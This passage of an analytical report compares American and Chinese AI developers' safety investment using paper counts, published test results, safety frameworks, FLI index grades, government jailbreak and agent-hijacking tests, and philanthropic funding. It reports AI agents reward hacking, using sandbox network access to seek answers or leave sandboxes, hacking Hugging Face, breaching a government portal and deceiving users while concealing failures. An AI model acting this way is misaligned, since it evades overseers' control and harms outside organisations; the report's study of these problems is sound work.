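Under the broad definition, the six American companies in the top ten have 1,331 articles and the three Chinese ones have 363, the same number as Google alone. The ratio of 3.7 to 1 is about twice the ratio between the two countries as a whole. The American companies account for up to 11% of American safety articles, and the Chinese companies for about 5% of Chinese ones. Chinese safety research therefore seems to depend more on universities than American research does, although companies just below the top ten could change these shares a little.

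Safety articles from Tencent and Alibaba are cited about twice as often as the average Chinese safety article, and more often than those from Meta, Amazon or IBM. Google is far ahead of the others, with about a third of its articles among the most-cited 10% for their year, compared with 14% of all American safety articles.

ETO doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from its top ten, but their size and age are probably much of the reason. A company needed 76 articles over six years to make the list. FLI lists 18 papers from Anthropic and 14 from OpenAI for 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic was founded only in 2021. Google, Microsoft and IBM have large research departments that work on many kinds of AI, so a study of bias in a hiring system or errors in medical imaging adds to their totals. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish much of their research on their own websites, which a database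 of scholarly articles may miss. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which companies take part in academic safety research, but it doesn't reliably show which ones work on aligning the most advanced models.

FLI uses its narrower count, of papers on extreme risks, as one of four indicators in the Existential Safety part of its index, which assesses how well companies are preparing for such risks. On this count, four American companies have a total of 123 papers, and Alibaba has four, the only ones from China. Alibaba and Meta have almost the same number of papers under the broad definition, but on the narrower count Meta has more than twice as many as Alibaba, and Anthropic has more than eleven times as many.

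The gap has existed for as long as FLI's list. American companies published 22 of these papers in 2023, 39 in 2024, 39 in 2025 and 23 in the first five months of 2026. Alibaba published none in 2023, one in 2024, two in 2025 and one in early 2026. Anthropic published 20 papers in 2025, more than all the other American companies combined.

The ratio of 31 to 1 probably exaggerates the difference. The American entries come mostly from a collection that a specialist built over years, while FLI found the Chinese ones in its own searches. Z.ai has no papers on the list, yet its co-founder Tang Jie co-wrote a 2025 position paper on aligning superhuman language models, according to *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026). FLI may have left it out for a good reason, such as treating it as university research. The index also omits Tencent, the Chinese company with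 the most safety articles in ETO's ranking. But even if FLI missed three Chinese papers for every one it found, the American companies would still have nearly eight times as many.

A gap that large is good evidence that the leading American companies invest more in research on extreme risks. It can't be converted into a difference in spending or staff, though, because companies differ in how many papers they publish per researcher. Olson estimates that OpenAI had about 200 full-time safety staff in early 2026 and that Anthropic had at most about 170. Yet Anthropic published more than twice as many of these papers as OpenAI in 2025.

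### Published test results

Test results are closer than research papers to the ordinary work of making a product safe. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result for 31 of them (3.6%), and the developer had published the result by launch for only nine (1.1%), The Indian Express reported in October. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The developers of the remaining 13 presumably wrote something about safety without giving a result that met the firm's standard.

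According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the reviewers searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding about a named model's harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general statements that a company had trained or tested a model for safety, nor did they count a flagship model's result for its other sizes and versions.

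For example, a developer might release a large model and four smaller versions on the same day. If its technical report gives the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded against the large model, SemiAnalysis counts one release with a result and four without. If the report appears a month later, the large model still counts among the 31 but not among the nine. If the report only mentions "extensive red-teaming", meaning that testers attacked the model to find its weaknesses, none of the five counts as a release with a result.

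SemiAnalysis and Baptista, in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, both caution that the lack of a published result does not prove that no test took place. Some tests did take place in private, since a company has to test a public chatbot before Chinese regulators will accept its filing. DeepSeek describes safety evaluations and simulated attacks in a general document about its models, but Arab48 points out that this description is not a result for a particular release. State bodies also run tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the industry ministry's think tank invited Chinese companies to register for its first assessments of the year.

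Concordia AI reviewed ten Chinese companies and found that five had published a safety evaluation. This looks much more favourable than the 3.6% figure for releases, but both can be right, because a company counts once it has published one evaluation, however many models it has released.

The nine companies in SemiAnalysis's study released an average of about 95 models each. Suppose ten companies release 95 models each, and five of them publish safety results for six models each while the other five publish none. Half of the companies would have published a safety evaluation, but only 30 of 950 releases, or 3.2%, would have results. Concordia AI's figure is better for judging how many companies can test a model and are willing to publish results at least once, while the share of releases with results is better for judging whether they do so regularly.

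The low percentage also depends on what SemiAnalysis counted as a release. It included 116 research models, and excluding them would raise the rate to at most 4.2%. Counting the smaller versions of each model separately matters much more. If every flagship came with nine other versions, the 857 releases would form about 86 families, and if each of the 31 results covered a different family, the rate would be 36%. Nobody has published such a recount, and the true figure could be much lower than 36% because several of the results may belong to the same family. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety, because companies name and divide their models differently.

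The study has no figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or system cards for some major launches, but a fair comparison would also have to include their small and experimental models. Counted the same way, the American rate would probably be well below 100% and probably well above the Chinese rate of 3.6%, though the second estimate is a guess. Without an American figure, the Chinese percentage does not measure a gap between the two countries.

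SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, though a developer could have published tests for one or two of them. For instance, Inferential Gap reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it gave results for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities and set up a public ledger of nearly 2,500 vulnerabilities the model had found. According to Colville, Z.ai later removed the ledger from its website, which now directs readers to state databases for future findings. Chinese companies that want to publish may therefore need to consider what the government will allow.

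FLI compares testing by Chinese and Western companies in the Risk Assessment section of its index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral failed. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess at the companies that failed.

They also found serious gaps in what the leaders publish. None of the nine companies had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Almost none had an independent review of its safety tests, and developers often pay the outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished after many of its staff had been using the model, so the results came too late to show whether that internal use was safe. Western companies publish more test results, but a long system card does not guarantee that the tests were adequate or done before anyone used the model.

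### Safety work inside technical reports

Some of the most informative Chinese publications on alignment are reports about new models and how companies trained them. According to Colville, technical papers from 2026 describe reward hacking at nearly every leading developer. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing because more capable agents explore more aggressively. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek described agents that used the network access in their sandboxes (closed test environments) to look for answers elsewhere. MiniMax reported reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in realistic chatbots, but did not say whether its agents had tried to leave their sandboxes.

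Besides describing incidents, Alibaba published a paper by its Qwen team in June 2026 on how to reward coding agents reliably. The team concluded that reward hacking is an inevitable result of training a model for a long time toward an imperfect objective, rather than a bug that developers can patch. In late September, Alibaba compared Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox to find answers, and Qwen3.8 also tried. Alibaba did not measure whether the attempts succeeded, so the results do not show whether the models could have escaped.

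Both papers appeared after FLI stopped collecting evidence, so they could not have raised Alibaba's total of four. Neither FLI nor ETO counts the passages in reports on new models. The reported list of subjects that SemiAnalysis accepted as safety results also omits reward hacking. A company could have several engineers working full time to stop its agents from cheating and still score zero on all three counts.

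This research is alignment in the strict sense, because it aims to change what the model tries to do. But developers also have a commercial reason to do it. A coding agent that copies its answers from GitHub can get full marks in training without learning to program, and a company that ignores this will build a worse product. The reports are therefore good evidence that Chinese companies invest in alignment problems that hinder building better models, but much weaker evidence that they invest in problems with no immediate commercial cost, such as supervising systems more capable than people.

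Technical reports sometimes contain ordinary safety results as well. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a figure deep in DeepSeek's papers showing that jailbreaks succeeded up to three times as often on its model as on comparable ones from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek deserves some credit for publishing a result unfavorable to its model.

Paper counts miss similar work in the West. OpenAI's system cards now include research on whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Rewarding or penalising that reasoning during training could teach a model to hide what it is doing. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally trained some released models this way to a limited extent. It told FLI that it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence of damage.

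These reports are an unreliable record of accidents because companies decide what goes into them. None of the Chinese papers that Colville examined describes a model breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or attacking an outside organisation's systems. Since 2025, Chinese rules have required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either. In OpenAI's case, the public first learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face. Colville argues that a victim in China would be less likely to speak out.

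Many Chinese companies also release their models' weights, which American companies mostly keep private. DeepSeek releases versions from partway through training too, which FLI considers useful to outside researchers. Researchers can compare these versions to see, for example, when a model learns to refuse requests. Releasing weights helps safety research, but it is weak evidence of investment in safety because it also attracts users and developers.

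### Commitments and safety frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and each agreed to publish a framework for assessing and managing severe risks. Seven of the nine companies in FLI's index have signed, and five of those seven had published a framework by June 2026.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Latest published framework as of June 2026 |
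|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Meta | Yes | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) |
| xAI | Yes | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) |
| Mistral | Yes | None |
| Z.ai | Yes | None |
| Alibaba | No | None |
| DeepSeek | No | None |

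Z.ai told investors in its prospectus that it was the only Chinese AI company to sign the Seoul commitments. But according to Inferential Gap, an independent tracker found no evidence that the company had carried out any of the five main parts by the February 2025 deadline. Z.ai's unpublished internal plan for controlling advanced AI may address some of the same issues, but the commitments call for a public framework.

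All three Chinese companies in FLI's index were among the 17 Chinese companies that signed industry commitments in December 2024. FLI's reviewers gave them a little credit for signing, but one dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Outsiders also have few ways to check whether the companies keep their commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes CnAISDA, the network of Chinese safety institutes, as more of an engagement platform than a supervision system, and as not yet set up to do significant testing of its own.

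Chinese companies can refer to a state framework from TC260. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* notes that the framework lists dangers similar to those in Anthropic's policy, including AI systems that help people obtain weapons of mass destruction or that copy themselves without permission. However, SemiAnalysis found that the framework's latest version does not require developers to do anything when a model reaches a given level of capability. A company that only follows the framework has therefore not committed to any particular action if its next model can help design a pathogen. FLI's reviewers called a strategy of relying entirely on government guidance for highly advanced AI "complete passivity."

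The Western frameworks are more specific, but several have become weaker. Google DeepMind promised in the first version of its framework to pause development or deployment in some circumstances, said in the second that it might, and removed the provision from the third. For its most severe risk level, Meta replaced an instruction to stop with one to develop the model with mitigations. OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Outsiders could see these changes because the companies had published the earlier wording, but they could not see a similar change to Z.ai's internal plan.

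Companies now publish safety frameworks partly because the law requires it. California requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish important changes within 30 days, and FLI links the recent updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. Some of the staff who write these frameworks are therefore doing compliance work, as are those who prepare filings for the Chinese internet regulator. Because American rules increasingly require public documents while the Chinese filing goes to officials, equal effort would leave a much smaller public record in China.

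Alignment also requires a developer to decide how its model should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies in the index that publish detailed specifications of that behavior. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which is about 28,000 words long. With such a document, an outsider can tell whether a model that refuses a request is malfunctioning or doing what its developer wanted. No Chinese company has published one, and neither have Google DeepMind, xAI or Mistral. Meta has promised to but has not yet done so.

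Z.ai made the largest recent promise by a Chinese company. In a letter to staff in July 2026, Tang Jie wrote that the company planned to commit resources on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan (about $1.5 billion), to interpretability research. Inferential Gap takes this as a sign that Z.ai is expanding its safety work. The sum would be unusually large for a company with ten or more staff in its Safety Center and no papers on FLI's list. It would be more than a third of the roughly $4 billion Z.ai was then raising by selling new shares.

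Z.ai also had to use the letter to persuade investors to put long-term research ahead of quick revenue, and it could easily abandon a plan that has no published schedule. A month later, the company took a more concrete step by staging the release of GLM-5.3 so that selected security partners would test the model before its weights were released. Inferential Gap believes this was the first time a Chinese developer had explicitly staged a release for safety reasons. It suggests also testing the promise by watching whether Z.ai starts hiring many interpretability researchers.

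Signatures alone are weaker evidence. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Yet Colville reports that Tang has named superintelligence and self-improving AI as Z.ai's goals. No leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed the statement, although some of their staff did.

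### FLI's grades

FLI's index combines most of this evidence into one grade for each company. The grades below are from the Summer 2026 edition, which uses evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B− |
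| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | C− | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

The scores use the American grade scale, on which an A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0. FLI's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Three of the domains are in the table, and the others are safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance and accountability. Seven outside experts, each working on the domains they know best, then grade the companies against fixed descriptions of good and bad practice and decide how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. OpenAI's 2.28 is close to the boundary between a C and a C+, and FLI reports it as a C+ in its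 text but a C in its table.

This method arguably rewards Western habits of disclosure. Three of the ten indicators for information sharing are based on whether a company has reported to a G7 scheme, signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, or signed the Seoul commitments. FLI notes that the Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country. Another indicator gives companies credit for answering FLI's survey.

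Disclosure can make a large difference to a company's score. Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, so raising one from an F to a C+ can add nearly 0.4 points. If Z.ai already runs thorough dangerous-capability tests in private, publishing them could lift it from 0.88 to about 1.26, almost level with Meta, without making any model safer. FLI acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety practice.

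The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has tried to meet the objection by giving its reviewers a guide to China's regulatory system that summarizes the relevant rules for each domain. The guide explains that binding rules shape what Chinese companies do, that many of them also follow voluntary technical standards, and that this may partly explain why they make fewer public promises. The panel also includes Zeng Yi, who heads a state-backed AI safety institute in Beijing. The guide seems to have had some effect. In the previous edition, from December 2025, FLI reported that reviewers had praised Chinese companies for practices that the law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. In the 2026 edition, FLI attributes Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades largely to China's regulations and not to leadership by the companies.

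This only partly answers the objection. Chinese companies benefit from credit for regulation where it exists, but FLI found no binding national rules in China on the risks of the most advanced models. On those risks, reviewers still have to rely mostly on what companies choose to publish. Mistral's last place is evidence against a simple bias in favour of Western companies, but not against a bias in favour of companies that publish a lot, because Mistral also discloses very little.

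The grades for current harms are a partial check because they depend more on outside benchmarks and reported incidents, although they also cover privacy and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C− for current harms, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. In risk assessment, where the evidence comes mainly from companies' own documents, Z.ai and Alibaba failed, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. A good part of the overall gap between these companies therefore reflects what they publish about their safety work, and the gap in how their products behave may be considerably smaller.

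## What the behaviour of released models shows about investment

Tests of released models might seem a way around the companies' silence about their budgets. The argument that Chinese companies invest less then goes roughly like this:

1. Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones.
2. A model's safeguards reflect its developer's investment in safety.
3. Chinese companies therefore invest less in safety than American ones.

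Chinese models have weaker safeguards than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The gap with other American models is much smaller, and Chinese models do better on some measures. Inferring investment from safeguards is less reliable, because some safeguards are cheap and some of the most expensive safety research has no effect on them.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

The broadest comparison comes from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, run by Concordia AI in China. It now covers 47 models and five areas of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score for skills that could be dangerous and a safety score for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks.

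According to Cognitive Revolution, the closed models, mostly American, lie on or slightly above the 45-degree line on a plot of capability and safety scores. The open-weight models, mostly Chinese, tend to lie below it. Rescaling the scores would move the line but not change which models have the higher safety scores.

This comparison is between closed and open models, though, and only indirectly between American and Chinese ones. The platform's first report, on the third quarter of 2025, found a much smaller gap. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI's summary of that report, describes open and closed models as about equally safe except in biology, where the open ones did notably worse. The gap may have widened since then, or the newer tests and models may have exposed it.

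Weak safeguards were common in both Chinese and Western models in 2025. On a test with 31 jailbreak methods, only 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. On one set of harmful biology questions, 15% of models refused more than four fifths, while 35% refused fewer than one fifth. Risk trends did not split by country either. Cyberattack, biological and chemical risks from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell, while loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, as did biological risk for Tencent's Hunyuan.

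In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These indices reflect both capability and safety, so they can rise steeply even if no safeguard gets worse.

### American and British tests

The US government tests Chinese models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Its best-known evaluation, the now dated *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents using that DeepSeek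 model were also 12 times as likely as those using the American models to be hijacked, meaning diverted from their task by instructions in an email or other text they read.

CAISI is hardly neutral. It did this work under a presidential plan for American AI, and the commerce secretary used the results to declare that American AI dominates. But the nonprofit FAR.AI found a similar weakness in a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the model on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. It blocked every direct harmful request, but jailbreaks that needed little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area.

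The results for Z.ai are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the model with other Chinese models and with American models, again all from OpenAI and Anthropic. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. Against attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones.

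GLM-5.2 did worse in biology, where it answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI graded how fully a model answered, not whether the answer was right, so a confident but useless reply counted against the model. GLM-5.2 also refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits for software flaws. Ten is a small sample, since a model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of ten about 6% of the time.

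Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the same weakness. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on networks. The model completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. The two institutes had switched off the service filters on the American models to measure their full abilities, so the test does not compare their safeguards with Kimi's. Concordia AI's newsletter has since reported that Kimi is curbing cyber offence.

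### Tests by a Chinese state body

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has also found serious weaknesses in Chinese models. In July 2025 it published safety and security ratings for 15 models: nine Qwen models from Alibaba, four GLM models from Z.ai and two models from DeepSeek. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. The tests covered coding models, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether the models would help with a biological weapon. CAICT included no Western models for comparison.

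The rated models came from three developers but fell into four risk classes, so at least one developer had models in more than one class. A company's overall safety budget cannot explain why its own models differ in risk.

CAICT has published other worrying results, mostly without naming the models. One Chinese reasoning model produced harmful output three times as often when testers tried to induce it. In a joint test with Ant Group, 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new kind of content security risk. CAICT's results for early 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. According to AI Safety in China, these agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

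### Testing a model and testing a service

A chatbot usually includes other software besides the model. Labenz asked several Chinese apps sensitive questions and sometimes saw an answer begin to appear, then be replaced by a refusal. The model had begun to answer, but a separate filter stopped it. Someone who downloads the model's weights and runs them gets the model without the filter.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters, but it tested the safeguards of the American models through their developers' services, with the filters on. CAISI acknowledges that testing the Chinese models through their companies' own services might have given different results, especially for safeguards. The 2025 tests had the same problem. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's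 weights locally, which it could not do with GPT-5 and Opus 4 because their weights are private.

Comparing one company's downloaded model with another company's filtered service can show a large gap even when both have invested the same amount. Suppose that two companies have identical models, which answer 40% of harmful requests, and identical filters, which block four fifths of those answers. Either service would let through 8%, but a tester who downloads the first company's model and uses the second company's service will record 40% for the first and 8% for the second.

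Filters probably don't explain the whole gap for DeepSeek. A filter would have to block about 91% of the harmful answers to bring its 94% down to the American 8%. A very good filter might do that, but when Struppek and colleagues ran their attacks through DeepSeek's official programming interface (API), nearly all of them succeeded. Any filters there did almost nothing to stop them, though DeepSeek's consumer app may have had better ones.

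According to Cognitive Revolution, Concordia AI also tests through the developers' own APIs where it can, so its scores are less open to this objection than CAISI's. CAISI's method is right for judging what a criminal could do with downloaded weights, but testing the service is a better way to judge what a company has invested, because the service includes the filters the company paid for.

Users can also retrain or alter an open-weight model until it stops refusing, which makes open models more dangerous than their scores suggest. This did not lower GLM-5.2's scores, because CAISI left the model's safeguards intact. Openness by itself does not make a model easy to jailbreak either. OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the American models in the 2025 comparison, is also open-weight, and TechRepublic reports that the American models complied with only 5% to 12% of harmful requests. If gpt-oss was in that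 part of the test, an open-weight model can resist public jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's did.

### Age, capability and language

Safeguards change quickly, so an old result can give an outdated picture of a company. Remler (2026) wrote in *Red Lines*, a June 2026 report for the American think tank Center for a New American Security, that agents using DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than those using American models to follow malicious instructions. That figure comes from a 2025 test of a model that was a year old when the report came out. Remler also notes that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, after long delays, which helps explain why people still cite the old one.

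A later DeepSeek model seems to be much safer. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that Fangcun, a Chinese safety company, found substantial improvements in DeepSeek's version 4.1, which matched or came close to leading closed models in several areas. Fangcun also found cases in which the model put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it. Global Times is a state newspaper and gives no scores, so this is weaker evidence than FAR.AI's. If the report is right, DeepSeek fixed much of the problem within months.

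The biology gap probably has more to do with training and filters than with age or capability. Chinese models are less capable than the best American ones, and CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. A weaker model might be worse at recognising a disguised request, but greater capability does not seem to make models safer. Concordia AI found in 2025 that reasoning models were far more capable than other models and about equally safe. CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 also included Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an older model with similar cyber capabilities, so GLM-5.2 was not compared only with newer or more capable models.

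The effect of prompt language is harder to assess because neither CAISI nor Struppek and colleagues split the results above by language. Chinese developers prepare their services for a regulator that reads Chinese, so their safeguards may well work better in Chinese than in English. If so, English tests would understate what these companies have done for their main users, but they would not understate the risk to everyone else.

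Evaluations also reflect the evaluator's values, so a Chinese developer that spends heavily on content control can look worse in an American evaluation because its controls are effective. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI (2025) has also given models a censorship score, the average percentage of party talking points that a model goes along with.

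### The comparison without OpenAI and Anthropic

Labenz argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American lead. Without them, he says, American companies would keep only a slim edge, with Google somewhat ahead of the rest. Every American model in CAISI's safeguard comparisons came from one of those two companies, so these government tests show how far Chinese models trail the American leaders, not how they compare with Gemini, Grok or Meta's models.

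The available evidence on jailbreaks fits Labenz's description. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told him that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the hardest to break, Gemini and Grok are a lot easier, and Chinese models are easier still. Concordia AI found in 2025 that only Claude and GPT models consistently scored above 80, which also puts Gemini and Grok in the same broad group as the Chinese models. Neither source gives enough detail to measure how much easier the Chinese models are to break than Gemini and Grok.

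The table gives rough averages for the five American and three Chinese companies graded by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). It covers their overall scores and their grades for current harms, which depend more on how products behave. The letter grades for current harms are converted to points, with a C− counting as 1.7 and a D− as 0.7.

| Group | Overall score | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
| All five American companies | 1.78 | 1.48 |
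| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | 1.33 | 0.90 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai | 0.74 | 1.37 |

Leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic removes a little under half of the American lead in the overall score. The rest may largely reflect disclosure, which the overall score rewards. For current harms, the American lead is small, and excluding the two companies turns it into a clear Chinese lead. Google DeepMind has the same grade as OpenAI on current harms, so the reversal is due entirely to Meta and xAI. With so few companies, changing one grade would move these averages a lot.

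Chinese models have weaker safeguards than those of the two American leaders. They are probably also slightly weaker than other American models at resisting jailbreaks, but they are not weaker than Meta's and xAI's models on current harms. People use the leaders' products far more than most of the others, which is a good reason to give them more weight when comparing how well users are protected, but does not make them typical of American companies' investment.

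### From safeguards to spending

Companies with more safety staff and research sometimes have safer models, but not always. xAI, which has hardly any safety staff by Olson's estimate, failed on current harms, while OpenAI, which has the largest team she counted, makes some of the hardest models to jailbreak. But Google DeepMind has published more papers on extreme risks than OpenAI, and Gemini is easier to jailbreak. Z.ai reported only a small team, which works on product safety, yet its GLM-5.2 resisted attacks better than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. A few people can apparently make a visible difference if they concentrate on what the tests measure.

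Some differences in how models behave reflect a developer's policy rather than its spending. Defenders also write exploits to check whether a flaw is serious, and a developer may let its model help them, knowing that criminals will benefit too. Another developer may block the whole subject, which annoys legitimate users but needn't cost more to build. Z.ai's model refused openly malicious requests but accepted requests to develop exploits when no malicious purpose was stated, which could be a deliberate choice, an oversight or both.

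Besides copying published safety methods, a developer can train its model on the outputs of a rival's better model, a technique called distillation. Remler describes it as a way for China to gain American capabilities cheaply. If those outputs include refusals, the new model may learn to refuse as well.

The most expensive research may not affect refusals. Work on interpretability or on supervising systems more capable than people could take years to change a product. The American lead in papers on extreme risks, for instance, is far larger than any difference in current harms. Model behaviour may therefore understate how much more the American leaders invest in long-term research. Tests of bare models may also overstate their lead in product safety.

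Strong safeguards against misuse don't mean that a model is aligned, and refusal rates don't measure the kinds of misbehaviour reported in both Western and Chinese models. OpenAI's models resist jailbreaks well, but they also hacked Hugging Face, and The Indian Express notes that Australia has blamed an OpenAI agent for breaching a government health portal. The newspaper also cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI agents deceived users, evaded restrictions and concealed failures in tests.

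Failing an easy test is stronger evidence about a developer's effort than passing one. According to Struppek and colleagues, a jailbreak that was already public for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on V4-Pro. Checking a new model against known attacks takes little work, so this is good evidence that DeepSeek had put little effort into that kind of robustness by spring 2026, whatever its total budget. The reported improvement in version 4.1 suggests that it has since done more. Repeating the same attacks on each company's service every few months, and recording how long known weaknesses go unfixed, would reveal much more about investment than a single ranking of models.

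## Who pays for safety research outside the companies

Universities, public institutes and nonprofits do much of the safety research that is too slow or too speculative to improve a product. In the West, private donors support many of the specialised nonprofits, while governments pay for testing institutes and some university research. In China, most of the work depends on the state, which runs the main universities and backs the largest institutes.

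Western funding amounts are partly public, but most Chinese amounts are unknown, so adding up the columns below would not show which side spends more.

| Source of money | West | China |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy for AI safety | $250–600 million a year, by one estimate | Unknown, apparently very little |
| National AI safety institutes | Britain £60 million a year, United States about $10 million | CnAISDA has no known budget, and its members' safety spending is unknown |
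| State grants to university researchers | Total unknown | Total unknown |
| Company grants to outside researchers | $7.5 million from OpenAI in February 2026, total unknown | Unknown |
| Commercial testing and filing services | Total unknown | A vendor's figure of 89 billion yuan for 2024, which is not credible for AI safety alone |

### Philanthropy in the West

ChinaTalk estimated in October 2026 that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test advanced models, at $5 million and $15 million. At the average of those two budgets, $10 million, donors could support 25 to 60 such organisations.

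The number of researchers provides another check. If donors supported 500 of the 604 technical safety researchers counted in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, ChinaTalk's range would equal $500,000 to $1.2 million per researcher. Few nonprofits spend that much, even including computing and offices. Either the count missed many people or much of the money goes to policy work, training and public campaigns. Donors' spending on technical research alone is probably nearer the bottom of the range, or below it. Both checks are crude, and adding up published grants would give a better estimate.

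Anthropic alone may spend about as much on computing power for safety as philanthropists give, so philanthropy matters more for what it can pay for than for its size. An American with an unusual idea can set up a nonprofit without government approval and needs to convince only one wealthy patron, according to the podcast Cognitive Revolution. Its host, Nathan Labenz, credits this freedom with producing essentially the whole Western AI safety community, which a few donors kept going when it was still on the fringe.

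One of the main funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It created the Georgetown research centre that houses the Emerging Technology Observatory, so private money also helped produce the best count of Chinese and American safety papers. In May 2026, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* carried a notice that Coefficient was hiring grantmakers with a China background and would fund more work on AI and US-China relations. Some of that money may well go to Western researchers who study China.

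ChinaTalk predicts that Western AI safety philanthropy will pass $1 billion in 2027, after companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The new donors would include people whose fortunes come from the companies that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise. They may sincerely want to reduce the risks, but a nonprofit funded by gifts of Anthropic shares could find it awkward to argue that Anthropic should stop training new models. As Western philanthropy grows, it may become less independent of the AI industry, though it is largely independent of the state.

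### Why China has no equivalent

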